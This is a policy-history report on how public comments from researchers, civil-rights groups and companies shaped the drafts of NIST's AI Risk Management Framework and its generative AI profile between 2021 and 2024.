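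But Brown had asked for much more than a mention. He wanted NIST to provide training on the pitfalls of powerful systems, monitor general systems after release for early signs of trouble, invest more in safety research, and develop safety requirements for government research funding. The concept paper includes none of these measures. Brown had also explained "aggregate risks" with ordinary examples. A self-driving car might fail only in rare conditions, but with enough cars on the road the failures would add up. A recommendation algorithm that radicalised 0.1% of its users could affect a whole society. NIST kept the phrase but left out the examples, so a reader could easily think it meant only spectacular disasters.

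### What Color of Change asked for

Color of Change, which campaigns for racial justice for Black Americans, was concerned with harms already happening. *Comments of Color Of Change* (Rejouis, 2021) described a Black couple with six-figure salaries and excellent credit whose mortgage application an algorithm had rejected about fifteen times. It also described a patient with one Black and three white grandparents who did not qualify for a kidney transplant. Patients in the United States became eligible when an estimate of their kidney function fell below 20, and the formula for that estimate took race into account. The patient scored 21 because his doctors entered him as Black. He would have scored 17 and qualified if they had entered him as white.

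Rejouis wanted NIST to direct companies to check their systems for bias before and during use, and to suspend any that discriminated until they had removed the bias. Developers and users would share the responsibility. She didn't trust companies to hire their own auditors and called for federal ones. She also argued that AI should advance racial equity, a more ambitious aim than avoiding discrimination.

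Rejouis wrote in one of her headings that the effects of discrimination "can be catastrophic". She meant that refusing a patient treatment may do irreversible harm, and that a biased algorithm in wide use repeats the harm across Black communities. Her argument partly resembles Brown's point about small effects at large scale. But NIST's passage on catastrophe concerns low-probability events, and the discrimination she described was not improbable.

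The concept paper did mention civil rights elsewhere. NIST named "threats to civil liberties and rights" as an example of the negative impacts that risk management should minimise, and put harmful bias first in a list of AI risks. It also added people who may experience "potential harm or inequities" because of AI as a fourth audience, alongside those who build, use and evaluate it. NIST called this audience a "key motivating factor" for the guidance and included affected communities among those who should take part in managing risk.

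So civil rights appears in more parts of the outline than catastrophic risk, which gets only two sentences, 66 words in all. But no phrase can be traced specifically to Color of Change. Berkeley had also written about civil rights and civil liberties, and Brown had quoted a White House memorandum that mentions both, so the highest grade available is matching substance only. The outline does not mention race, discrimination, audits or the suspension of biased systems, the specific things Rejouis wanted.

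Some civil-rights groups also commented on a different NIST document. The website of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.) lists both a comment on the AI RMF and a joint comment by 20 civil-rights and community organisations on NIST's separate paper about bias in AI. Counting only AI RMF submissions therefore underestimates how much these groups told NIST.

### Audits, whistleblowers and the option to stop

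Berkeley and Color of Change had different priorities but overlapped on enforcement. The Berkeley researchers "strongly" recommended governance mechanisms that included independent audits, complaints and redress, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Rejouis attached principles for legislation that also included independent audits and whistleblower protection. NIST left all of this out. In its sketch of the govern function, it asked for clear responsibilities, periodic review, adequate resources, documentation and a diverse team.

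An omission from the eight-page outline is weak evidence that NIST rejected a proposal, because NIST had left the subcategories column blank and invited suggestions for more categories.

Respondents had disagreed, though, about avoiding risks, which NIST's request had counted as one way of responding to them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected that avoidance was "infeasible" for any technology and wanted NIST to concentrate on reducing risks. UC Berkeley wanted the framework to encourage organisations to consider avoiding any system that posed unacceptable risks to rights, values or safety.

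In the concept paper, NIST kept avoidance among the options under manage. Under map, it added that an organisation's findings may lead it to stop development or not to deploy. NIST did not do what the Chamber wanted, and Berkeley got part of what it wanted, since NIST presented stopping as an option without encouraging it. A table at the end of the concept paper repeats the list of options without "avoided". This is probably a slip, since in the same table organisations assess whether they should develop or deploy a system "in the first place".

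### The replies of January 2022

Several trade associations replied to the concept paper, including BSA (2022), which represents business software companies, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents the car industry (*Request for Comment on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework Concept Paper*, 2022).

Future of Life Institute's *FLI Response to NIST Concept Paper* (2022) thanked NIST for its "sensible inclusion" of low-probability, high-consequence risks and of alignment, in wording that had come from the institute itself. Above all, the institute wanted every part of the framework to cover foundation models and other general-purpose systems. It also wanted NIST to recognise a class of risk so high that no precautions would make it acceptable, and perhaps to list examples, such as AI-powered viruses and the development of AI by recursive self-improvement, in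 which a system repeatedly improves itself.

NIST had widened the definition of risk to include good outcomes as well as bad ones. The institute also worried that this might lead staff under commercial pressure to fill their risk assessments with benefits, and suggested that organisations record how they had weighed benefits against harms. It proposed many small edits as well, such as making "domain" and "use" plural, because one system may have several of each.

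The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) published *Response to NIST AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper*, a reply by Cambridge researchers, including some from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. They mainly asked NIST to keep the proposed framework and "not water it down". They also quoted the catastrophe passage in full and recommended keeping it in the first draft. Two separate groups praised the passage, but NIST had taken its wording from one of them.

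The Cambridge researchers had several proposals of their own:

- People who buy AI systems for companies and governments might become a fifth audience, because they often struggle to find out whether a product works as advertised.
- Foundation models should have their own profile, because many applications may depend on one model and fail together.
- Risks that nobody can yet measure should not "fall through the cracks". Here they quoted the Chamber, which had also wanted guidance on unmeasurable risks, though it was more worried about limits on innovation.
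- NIST might add a fifth function, "Share", for exchanging information and good practice.

NIST did not adopt the last proposal, and version 1.0 has the original four functions. In July 2024, NIST published something close to the foundation-model profile, but an executive order had been issued in the meantime, so the Cambridge researchers can claim little credit for it.

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) also sent recommendations. One, according to DataGuidance's *USA* (2022), was that NIST should stay consistent with earlier work. ITI also asked NIST to explain how risks differ between systems that deal with people and systems that don't. The first draft evidently did not satisfy it, because it repeated the request in April 2022, calling it "imperative". ITI had also wanted more on what happens after deployment, including the risks of retiring a system, and was still asking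 for this when it commented on the second draft.

UC Berkeley's researchers replied in January as well, as Barrett and colleagues noted when they commented on the first draft that spring.

NIST said the first draft, published in March 2022, "incorporates the feedback received". Some commenters agreed. The Consumer Technology Association, which represents technology companies, wrote that many of its comments on the concept paper had gone into the draft. Staff of the Urban Institute, a think tank, had given NIST their views on the concept paper in a listening session. In *Comments on NIST Initial Draft of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2022), they wrote that they were also pleased with the draft, especially its scope and audience.

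## From the first draft to version 1.0 of the framework, March 2022 to January 2023

The researchers at the University of California, Berkeley were less satisfied with the first draft. NIST had used two sentences on catastrophic risk from the Future of Life Institute in the concept paper, but it left them out of the first draft, and the word "catastrophic" no longer appeared in the running text. In *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) told NIST that the draft did not sufficiently cover AI risks, "especially systemic and societal risks". They proposed about two dozen changes, the first of which was to restore the two sentences.

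NIST published a second draft in August 2022 and version 1.0 in January 2023. By then it had received about 400 sets of formal comments on its drafts from more than 240 organisations.

### Who commented on the first draft

NIST's list of comments on the first draft has 90 entries. Nearly half are from companies and trade associations, including Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the US Chamber of Commerce, and more than two dozen are from individuals. Others are from research organisations such as the Bipartisan Policy Center and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The groups most clearly focused on frontier safety are the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the Berkeley researchers had similar concerns.

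No civil-rights group is on the list of those who sent written comments on the March draft, not even Color of Change, which had written to NIST in 2021. Mozilla and the Urban Institute come closest. Civil-rights groups may still have reached NIST's staff in other ways, such as at the March workshop or through comments on NIST's separate paper about bias. But their written comments on the March draft can't explain any change in how the August draft treats discrimination, because there were none.

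### From three groups of characteristics to one list

In March 2022, NIST sorted the things that make AI trustworthy into three groups. Technical characteristics were those that designers and developers control directly and can measure by standard criteria. Socio-technical characteristics concerned how people use and perceive a system, and NIST thought nobody could yet measure them automatically. Guiding principles were broader social norms and values.

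| Text | What makes AI trustworthy |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | Technical characteristics: accuracy, reliability, robustness, resilience or machine-learning security. Socio-technical characteristics: explainability, interpretability, privacy, safety, managing bias. Guiding principles: fairness, accountability, transparency |
| August 2022 | Validity and reliability; safety; fairness, with bias managed; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy ("privacy-enhanced") |
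| January 2023 | The same seven, with fairness moved from third place to last and "bias" changed to "harmful bias" |

Barrett and colleagues objected that the line between technical and socio-technical was not clear-cut, because people have to use judgement about all of these things. NIST's own account of accuracy supports them, since it called the threshold for acceptable error "highly context-dependent". A hospital, for example, can count how many of a language model's discharge letters contain errors, but it has to judge how many errors are acceptable.

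The Berkeley researchers wanted NIST to at least note that the groups overlapped, but NIST removed the groups altogether. It also extended its sentence about the need for human judgement, which in March had covered only the socio-technical characteristics, to the whole list. In January, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) added that all the characteristics are "socio-technical system attributes", which is very nearly the researchers' objection. Other commenters may also have complained about the groups, so these changes can't be credited to the researchers alone.

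NIST introduced the August list with "Trustworthy AI is:", as if the seven items were a complete definition. Amazon Web Services asked NIST not to make the list exclusive, and in version 1.0 the characteristics of trustworthy systems "include" the seven. The change matches Amazon's request, but it is also close to what the Berkeley researchers had written in April, when they called the earlier list "not comprehensive". The word "include" is much too common to show whose comment mattered.

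### The passage on stopping development

The strongest advice in the framework first appeared in the second draft, in August 2022. NIST wrote that if negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, "development and deployment should cease in a safe ..." until the organisation has sufficiently mitigated the risks.

In March, NIST had written only that some systems present unacceptable risks and that the question in such cases is "whether an AI system should be designed, developed, or deployed at all", without answering it. Barrett and colleagues asked NIST to keep and expand this passage so that organisations would consider "entirely avoiding" any system that posed unacceptable risks to rights, values or safety. They separately asked NIST to restore the sentences on catastrophic risk. NIST replaced the March passage with a new one that partly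 meets both requests.

The Berkeley researchers cited a precedent for the word "catastrophic". NIST's cybersecurity framework refers readers to a catalogue of security controls, which refers them to a guide on risk assessment that includes a rating for a "catastrophic adverse effect", so NIST would not be adopting a new or alarming word. The researchers also argued that the risk was growing, because a fault in one general-purpose model, such as GPT-3 or PaLM, could cause failures in several critical sectors at once.

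Berkeley is a likely source for the passage, but its researchers' proposals match the passage only in substance. In April they had not proposed halting work until the risks were under control. Color of Change had made a similar proposal in 2021, when it wanted companies to suspend discriminatory AI systems until they had removed the bias. The condition that "severe harms are actually occurring" also fits the mortgage and kidney cases that Color of Change described better than it fits an improbable disaster. But NIST had published two texts after the 2021 proposal without any such advice, so the link to Color of Change is weaker than the link to Berkeley.

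NIST brought back only some adjectives, not the Future of Life Institute's original advice to emphasise the combined risk from improbable events and to ensure the alignment of advanced systems. In the concept paper, NIST had singled out effects that are "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact". In August it no longer singled out any type of risk, and wrote instead that effects can be "long- or short-term, high- or low-probability", systemic or local, and large or small in their impact.

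In September, the same UC Berkeley team's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) asked NIST to keep the passage on stopping, and NIST kept it with some changes.

| August 2022 | January 2023 | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| "In some cases" | "In cases" | Stronger: the advice now covers every case that meets the condition |
| "the highest risk" | "unacceptable negative risk levels" | Depends on what the organisation accepts |
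| "negative impacts are imminent" | "significant negative impacts are imminent" | Weaker: minor impacts no longer count |
| Three conditions | The same conditions after "such as" | Stronger: other conditions may count too |
| "sufficiently mitigated" | "sufficiently managed" | Weaker: an organisation can manage a risk without reducing it |

The last change matters because NIST included transferring and accepting a risk as possible responses, so a developer could, in principle, buy insurance and consider the risk managed. The developer also decides which risks are unacceptable, since NIST prescribes no level of risk tolerance in any of the three texts.

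NIST balanced the passage with a caution, also added in August, that trying to eliminate risk entirely "can be counterproductive". Both are in the same short section of version 1.0, so a company that wants to continue and an employee who wants it to stop can each quote that section. The caution resembles the Chamber of Commerce's 2021 complaint that avoiding risk was infeasible.

### Five requests from the Centre for the Governance of AI

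The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, asked for five changes to the first draft: more weight on unlikely but high-impact risks, a characteristic for misuse, a guiding principle of alignment with human values, internal audit, and frequent review.

NIST gave more weight to severity than to improbability. The passage on stopping covers catastrophic risks, and in version 1.0 NIST added that safety risks involving possible serious injury or death need the most urgent attention. But by August NIST had deleted the March draft's only sentence about improbable risks. That sentence was badly worded, describing some risks as improbable in the short term but with "a high likelihood for adverse impacts", and Barrett and colleagues had suggested a corrected version. After the deletion, the next sentence still began "Other risks", although the draft no longer mentioned any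 risks for these to differ from.

NIST never made misuse a characteristic. In March, it wrote under resilience that a system should withstand "unexpected or adversarial use of the model or data", and in August it kept the phrase. In version 1.0 it added "(or abuse or misuse)" after "use". As the Berkeley researchers explained in September, an adversary may attack an AI system or use it to attack someone else. The addition fits poorly under resilience, which mainly concerns attacks on the system. A chatbot that helps a criminal may itself be secure, and the added words give its developer little guidance on how to deal with such misuse.

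The requested principle of alignment with human values is missing from both later texts. NIST no longer had a group of guiding principles to add it to. It also dropped a remark in the March draft about whether a system's outputs "are aligned with societal values". The closest sentence in version 1.0 is about how responsible practices can help align decisions about a system with "intended aim and values", but this concerns the decisions people make about AI rather than alignment itself.

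Comments about internal audit had no more success. An internal audit department works for the organisation but is independent of the managers it checks, and it usually reports to the board. NIST already wanted people other than a system's main developers, ideally outsiders, to help assess it. In August it kept that idea and added that independent review can reduce bias and conflicts of interest. In version 1.0, NIST described separating the people who build and use models from those who verify them as a best practice. An organisation could do all of this without an internal audit department.

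NIST even removed some references to auditing. The March draft listed "auditing of AI systems" among the activities that needed policies, but the August draft did not. In both drafts NIST wrote that organisations often check deployed systems through "ongoing audits or monitoring", but in version 1.0 it changed this to "ongoing testing or monitoring". The Institute of Internal Auditors had also commented on the first draft, so NIST was probably aware of the subject.

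Frequent review could mean that companies should often re-examine their own risk management, or that NIST should often re-examine the framework. The March draft already recommended "periodic review" by companies, and version 1.0 adds that they should decide how often to do it, so a company that chose to do it once every ten years would still comply. NIST also promised to review the framework regularly and expects to complete a review with formal public input by 2028. NIST is now revising version 1.0 for another reason, a White House order to delete certain subjects.

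The Centre got part of what it wanted on improbable risks, misuse and review, and nothing on alignment or audit. There is no good evidence that its submission caused any of the three partial successes. The Berkeley researchers had also asked for more on catastrophic risk, and the wording on misuse almost certainly came from them.

### Wording from Berkeley

The best evidence of influence in the whole process concerns small edits that the Berkeley team requested in September.

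| Second draft | UC Berkeley's request | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| "adversarial use" | "use (or abuse/misuse)" | "adversarial use (or abuse or misuse)" |
| Organisations "will want to identify and track emergent risks" | Their efforts "will be enhanced by identifying and tracking emergent risks" | The requested words |
| "Intended purpose" | Use the plural, and add other "potentially beneficial uses" | "Intended purposes, potentially beneficial uses" |
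| "risks and impacts" | Write "potential impact" where nothing has happened yet | "risks and potential impacts" |
| "trustworthy characteristics" | "trustworthiness characteristics" | "trustworthiness characteristics" |

Any one of these matches could be a coincidence, and the Future of Life Institute had also asked for plurals in January 2022, but together the matches are convincing. NIST copied the full 13-word request on emergent risks exactly. It seems to have liked the phrase, since it wrote in the fairness section of version 1.0 that organisations' risk management efforts "will be enhanced by recognizing and considering" cultural differences.

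The request about misuse is also an example of persistence. Barrett and colleagues made it in April, NIST ignored it, and they repeated it in the same words in September. Anyone comparing only the first two drafts would have recorded the request as a failure.

By August, NIST had acted on several of their April requests. They had asked NIST to distinguish people who develop AI from people who deploy it, and to classify everyone involved by role or activity. NIST replaced its four groups of stakeholders with a list of roles and tasks. They had also objected to a claim that the framework would respond to new risks "rather than enumerating all known risks in advance", because NIST did ask organisations to identify known risks. NIST deleted the claim but did not use their proposed replacement. They had wanted a diagram of potential harms to include a separate column for harms to society or the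 environment. NIST instead added environmental harms to an existing column, and in September they listed this among the improvements.

Other requests failed. The researchers suggested that NIST give examples of risk thresholds, perhaps based on the European Union's draft AI Act. NIST instead removed most of its discussion of thresholds and told organisations to define a "reasonable risk tolerance" where no other guidelines exist. The researchers also wanted NIST to recognise data annotators, the workers, often outsourced, who label the examples AI systems learn from. The August list of roles includes data engineers and data providers but not annotators.

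Their largest request concerned the Playbook. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, had written guidance on catastrophic risks with NIST's framework in mind. In September the team asked NIST to cite this paper in the Playbook or, better, to adapt several pages of it. Those pages tell organisations to look for ways in which people could misuse a system at every major stage of its life, and to include security staff in the search. They also list things that could lead to catastrophic consequences for society:

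- failures that strike several critical services together
- bias that affects a large part of the population in the same way
- systems that help to improve the most advanced AI
- goals that a system satisfies literally while doing harm

The item on bias is important because it treats discrimination as a possible catastrophe, as Color of Change had done in 2021. The same pages include questions about how an AI system might affect human rights, including equal protection, privacy and peaceful assembly. Sorting requests by the type of group that made them would hide this overlap. Some of the material on systemic risks came from the Future of Life Institute, so the two submissions were again not fully independent.

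### What companies got

Comments from the consultancy Avanade are especially easy to trace because Chris McClean, who wrote them, attached them to particular passages in both drafts. Many of those passages changed afterwards.

| Avanade's note | Text with the note | Next text |
|---|---|---|
| Security and resilience are different things | "security (resilience)" | "related but distinct characteristics" |
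| Safety should include mental health | An example about factories and roads | "physical or psychological harm" |
| Trustworthiness and risk are not simple opposites | "inversely related" | Trustworthiness "can also contribute to a reduction of AI risks" |
| Security concerns the system as well as its data | "training and output data" | "the system and its training and output data" |
| Protecting rights and safety creates trust, not the reverse | "Cultivating trust" will help preserve rights | Managing risks will "in turn, cultivate public trust" |
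| "New markets" are not a standard benefit | "and new markets" | Phrase removed |

The first three notes are on the March draft and the others on the August draft. Most are requests only for clearer or more accurate wording, the type of comment that did best in the Mercatus Center's study. NIST was rewriting heavily anyway and replaced most of the overview between August and January, so some of these passages would have changed without Avanade's comments. The note on security is the strongest evidence of influence, because NIST added what McClean had said was missing.

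McClean had less success with the list of characteristics. He thought "privacy-enhanced" sounded like a marketing slogan, and he argued that only people and organisations can be accountable, not systems. NIST kept both terms. He also found it odd that organisations could carry out the functions in any order, and NIST did not change this either.

The gain on mental health lasted only one draft. In August, NIST's definition of safety included words about physical or psychological harm, which NIST attributed to an international standard. In January, it attributed a shorter definition without those words to the same standard. NIST may have been correcting a misquotation, but the definition no longer mentions psychological harm, which matters more now that millions of people confide in chatbots.

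McClean may also have affected the passage on stopping development. In August it was in a section on risk tolerance, where he commented that priorities come from measuring risks, not from an organisation's tolerance of them. In version 1.0 NIST moved the passage to a new section called "Risk Prioritization".

The Information Technology Industry Council, the trade association that was happy to see its earlier feedback in the second draft, saw more of it in version 1.0. The council had been asking since January 2022 for an explanation of how risks differ between systems that interact with people and systems that don't. Neither draft included one. In version 1.0, NIST wrote that systems whose outputs affect people, or that learn from sensitive personal data, may need higher priority at first, while systems that interact only with other computers and learn from non-sensitive data may need lower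 priority. NIST warned that the latter can also affect safety or society.

The association had also asked for more on the risks of retiring a system, and was still asking in September. Version 1.0 has a new subcategory on "decommissioning and phasing out AI systems safely". Both changes match the association's requests in substance, and the timing fits. It had asked for the first change repeatedly over most of a year, much as Berkeley had with misuse.

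BSA, the association of business software companies, submitted comments on the first draft and a chart comparing frameworks. NIST had asked whether the draft was consistent with other frameworks, so the chart was relevant, but the effect of a comparison on later text is hard to trace. Both drafts had a table matching NIST's characteristics with terms from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the European Union and a US executive order, but version 1.0 has no such table. In August, though, NIST had invited people to contribute such comparisons to an online resource centre, so it may have intended to publish them there.

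Some changes would please companies, but it is harder to say who requested them. In August, NIST added "pro-innovation" to the qualities the framework should have. In version 1.0, it wrote that efforts to improve transparency should take account of their cost to the organisation and "the need to safeguard proprietary information". It also wrote that training data may be subject to copyright. Record companies would welcome that sentence, and the Recording Industry Association of America had commented on the first draft. Its submission is a good place to look for the request, but the association's interest in copyright is not evidence that it made one.

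### Rights and affected communities

No civil-rights group commented on the first draft, so the best available test is to follow the passages such groups would have cared about, several of which became weaker.

In March, NIST wanted organisations to take full account of diversity, equity, accessibility and cultural considerations from people whom AI might affect. It also wanted them to let teams decide "if and how to develop and deploy AI systems" in light of those considerations. In August, NIST changed this category to "robust stakeholder engagement" and removed the teams' power to decide. In January, it changed the wording to "robust engagement with relevant AI actors". NIST's definition of AI actors is broad enough to include affected communities, but a company could satisfy this wording by consulting only its suppliers.

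Avanade may have contributed to the August change by accident. McClean had noted that neither of the detailed steps under the category supported its focus on diversity and equity. NIST could have added steps that did, but it removed the focus instead. This resolved the inconsistency but may have left the text further from what some readers wanted. NIST did add accessibility to another category, on the diversity of an organisation's workforce.

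The treatment of accountability also changed with each text.

| Text | Who is accountable |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | Operators and their organisations "should be answerable and held accountable" for outcomes |
| August 2022 | Anyone seeking to hold actors accountable should consider their "shared responsibility" |
| January 2023 | Anyone seeking accountability should consider "the role of AI actors" |

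The August wording partly resembles Color of Change's request that developers and users share responsibility. But the group wanted shared responsibility so that more people would be held accountable for discrimination, and NIST's version could have the opposite effect because each party can blame the others.

The March draft was bolder in places about the option not to deploy than anything that followed, except for the passage on stopping. In its discussion of fairness, NIST wrote that "sometimes the harm of a system is in its existence", even if the system passes every statistical test. A campaigner against police facial recognition could have cited that sentence, but NIST deleted it in August. NIST also replaced a condition that a system's benefits should outweigh its risks with a weaker instruction to base the comparison on proper analysis. In both later texts, NIST still says organisations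 should make a "go/no-go decision" after studying a system's context, but it gives them less help with the reasons for saying no.

Consultation also became more optional. In the August draft, understanding a system's context "necessitates" a broad set of perspectives, including those of external stakeholders. In version 1.0, such perspectives only enhance that understanding, and how much an organisation consults outsiders may depend on the system's risk and the organisation's policies.

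There were gains as well. In March, NIST treated the absence of harmful bias as necessary for fairness. In August it added that a system may still be unfair after its biases are mitigated, for example because disabled people can't use it. Version 1.0 adds that such a system may worsen existing disparities. It also states that people harmed by a system "are not always direct users", and describes the framework as "rights-preserving". McClean had made the point about direct users in April, citing people targeted by facial recognition and pedestrians in the path of a driverless car. So a consultancy made at least one request that a civil-rights group might have made.

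On balance, NIST expanded its description of unfairness but asked organisations to do less about it. Nobody can tell from the texts whether civil-rights groups would have prevented this by commenting on the first draft. But the Berkeley researchers defended passages they liked and repeated requests NIST had ignored, and nobody listed as commenting on the first draft had a similar mission to defend the passages on affected communities.

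### Requests and outcomes

In the table below, "Barrett and colleagues" refers to the Berkeley team's April submission and "UC Berkeley" to its September submission. Outcomes refer to version 1.0 unless the table gives another date. No request is graded "acknowledged by NIST" because NIST thanked commenters only in general terms.

| Request | Who asked | Outcome | Evidence grade |
|---|---|---|---|
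| Restore the sentences on catastrophic risk | Barrett and colleagues | Partly adopted | Matching substance only |
| Encourage organisations to avoid unacceptable risks | Barrett and colleagues | Partly adopted | Matching substance only |
| Keep the passage on stopping development | UC Berkeley | Adopted, with changes | None applies, as the passage was already there |
| Qualify the split between technical and socio-technical | Barrett and colleagues | Adopted | Matching substance only |
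| Mention abuse and misuse under resilience | UC Berkeley | Adopted | Matching wording |
| Reword the sentence on emergent risks | UC Berkeley | Adopted | Matching wording |
| Cover several purposes and other beneficial uses | UC Berkeley | Adopted | Matching wording |
| Give examples of risk thresholds | Barrett and colleagues | Not adopted in the framework | No trace |
| Give improbable, high-impact risks more weight | Centre for the Governance of AI | Partly adopted | Matching substance only |
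| Add a characteristic for misuse | Centre for the Governance of AI | Partly adopted | Matching substance only |
| Add a principle of alignment with human values | Centre for the Governance of AI | Not adopted | No trace |
| Recommend internal audit | Centre for the Governance of AI | Not adopted in the framework | No trace |
| Review frequently | Centre for the Governance of AI | Partly adopted | Matching substance only |
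| Separate systems that deal with people from those that don't | Information Technology Industry Council | Adopted | Matching substance only |
| Cover the risks of retiring a system | Information Technology Industry Council | Partly adopted | Matching substance only |
| Make the list of characteristics non-exclusive | Amazon Web Services | Adopted | Matching substance only |
| Include the system, not just its data, under security | Avanade | Adopted | Matching wording |
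| Include mental health under safety | Avanade | Adopted in August 2022, then removed from the definition | Matching substance only |
| Replace "privacy-enhanced" | Avanade | Not adopted | No trace |
| Suspend discriminatory systems until the bias is gone | Color of Change (2021) | Partly adopted | Matching substance only, and weak |

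## How the generative AI profile was drafted and cut, and what companies asked for

President Biden signed the executive order behind the profile on 30 October 2023, and NIST released the final text 270 days later, on 26 July 2024. In Tech Policy Press' *NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order*, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called NIST's work on the April drafts "really quite heroic", given its shortage of money and staff and the White House's six-month deadline.

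NIST planned to base the draft on the responses to its December 2023 request for information and on the output of its open, online Generative AI Public Working Group. The final profile, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), says the group considered only four subjects: governance, testing before release, disclosure of incidents, and content provenance (records of where a piece of content came from and how it has changed). The suggested actions mainly cover these four. NIST chose this focus before it had a draft, so commenters who asked in June 2024 for much more on copyright or energy use were asking it to go beyond its plan.

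### The responses to the request for information

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) analysed what respondents wrote about standards and about red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. Of the five groups of respondents, individuals and civil-society organisations sent the most comments, industry also sent many, and academic groups and government agencies sent the fewest.

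The grouping has at least one mistake. Feffer and colleagues cite the US Chamber of Commerce and the National Federation of Independent Business as examples of government agencies, but both represent businesses, so industry's share was somewhat larger than their chart shows.

Individuals mostly wrote short, angry comments about companies that train AI on artists' work without consent. Small companies often used their responses to advertise products that might help NIST, while large ones described their own testing and recommended policies. A couple of right-wing groups urged NIST not to carry out the executive order.

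Companies and civil-society groups agreed that the order defined red-teaming too vaguely. Several respondents, including OpenAI and Mozilla, also wanted NIST to distinguish tests of a model from tests of the whole system around it. OpenAI said it retests ChatGPT when the interface changes, even if the model does not.

Commenters disagreed about who should test AI systems. Google wanted external red-teaming only "where necessary and technologically feasible", and thought companies need not publish most of the weaknesses they find. Intel wanted red teams to start with technical experts and add specialists from other fields as needed. Mozilla called for independent testing, and the Center for AI Safety wanted red teams to represent the people expected to use the system.

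The final profile is a compromise. NIST recommends both internal and external evaluations, and wants participants who know the setting or represent the people in it. But it wants the strength of independent evaluations to be proportional to the risks. Testers in red-teaming and similar exercises must not be directly involved in developing the model they test, so a company can still use staff from another team.

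### Who commented on the draft

NIST posted the draft on 29 April 2024 along with three other documents and set a 2 June deadline for comments on all of them. The Federal Register notice did not appear until 7 May, which left anyone who relied on it 26 days to read all four.

The table sorts the 82 submissions on NIST's list by each submitter's main activity, judged mostly by name.

| Category | Number | Submitters |
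|---|---|---|
| Companies | 27 | AI & Partners, Amazon, Booz Allen Hamilton, Credo AI, Elastic, EPAM, HiddenLayer, Hugging Face, IBM, Infosys, Kaiser Permanente, Leela AI, Lockheed Martin, Magnit, Meta, Metashore, Microsoft, Nava, Northrop Grumman, OpenAI, Oracle, Sema, SonarSource, stackArmor, TRACE3, Unlearn.AI, Wiley |
| Trade associations | 11 | ACT, AdvaMed Imaging, American Bankers Association, BSA, Consumer Technology Association, CTIA, Information Technology Industry Council, three music associations (jointly), Software & Information Industry Association, TechNet, USTelecom |
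| Individuals | 13 | Twelve people, one of whom wrote twice |
| Frontier-safety groups | 9 | Apollo Research, Center for AI Policy, Centre for the Governance of AI, Conjecture, Control AI, FAR AI, Future of Life Institute, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, METR |
| Universities and colleges | 6 | Johns Hopkins, MIT, Scripps, Stanford, Syracuse, UC Berkeley |
| Civil-rights and consumer groups | 5 | Electronic Privacy Information Center, National Fair Housing Alliance (with the National Community Reinvestment Coalition), Public Knowledge, Queer in AI, Transparency Coalition.AI |
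| Public authorities | 2 | Tennessee attorney general (with 13 states), Invest India |
| Research, standards and professional bodies, or unclear | 9 | Artificial Intelligence and Business Analytics Group, Centre for Information Policy Leadership, Data & Society, InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards, Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group, Security Practice Group, SimPPL, Society of Actuaries, UL Research Institutes |

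Companies and trade associations sent 38 of the 82 submissions, or 46%. Individuals sent only 13, although they had been among the largest groups of respondents to the request for information. They may find it easier to answer an open question than to comment on hundreds of numbered actions.

The list has no names beginning with G. Google's absence is surprising because it had commented on the framework's first draft and on the request for information. But commenters could also file through the federal docket, NIST-2024-0001, so Google may have commented there. Anthropic is also missing, although the list has 13 entries under A.

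Sixty-two submissions arrived on the last day, a Sunday. Four arrived later, although NIST had warned that it might not consider late submissions. One of the four came from the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), whose members include publishers, software companies and data providers. SIIA dated its letter 2 June, but NIST recorded it on 3 June. NIST seems to have used the letter anyway.

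### How the text changed as a whole

The draft had more than 400 suggested actions, according to *Mitigating Generative AI Risks*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The final text has "just over 200", according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*. The description of the risks, which comes before the actions, did not get shorter; the introduction to the actions is on page 11 of the draft and starts on page 12 of the final text.

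Commenters cited the draft's actions by number, so the draft had at least as many actions on each subject as the highest number they cited for that subject.

| Subject | Actions in the draft (at least) | Actions in the final text |
|---|---|---|
| Documenting and communicating risks (Govern 4.2) | 10 | 3 |
| Suppliers and other third parties (Govern 6.1) | 15 | 10 |
| Legal risks of components and data (Map 4.1) | 12 | 10 |
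| Choosing ways to measure risk (Measure 1.1) | 19 | 9 |
| Security and resilience (Measure 2.7) | 21 | 9 |
| Transparency and accountability (Measure 2.8) | 13 | 4 |
| Privacy (Measure 2.10) | 14 | 3 |

These counts probably exaggerate how much content NIST removed, because some of the final actions combine several tasks. For example, one action on incidents involving suppliers includes writing a response plan, sharing it, assigning responsibility for it, rehearsing it, improving it and checking it against the law.

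Both versions have 12 risks, but NIST renamed four of them.

| Draft | Final text | Position |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN Information (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons) | CBRN Information or Capabilities | 1st in both |
| Dangerous or Violent Recommendations | Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | 3rd in both |
| Environmental | Environmental Impacts | 5th in both |
| Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization | Harmful Bias or Homogenization | 11th, then 6th |

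Both lists are alphabetical, so the first row doesn't show that NIST considers weapons the most serious risk. Bias, in the last row, moved up only because its new name starts with H. NIST missed one of the old names, "Dangerous or Violent Recommendations", which still appears in a footnote in the final text.

The most important change was to the instructions for using the actions. In the draft, NIST labelled some actions "foundational" and wrote that organisations should consider them "the minimum set of actions to be taken". SIIA (2024) counted over 315 with this label, roughly three quarters of the total. NIST dropped the label in the final text, which has fewer actions in total than the draft had in its minimum set. NIST now calls every action a suggestion and lets organisations decide which ones apply to them.

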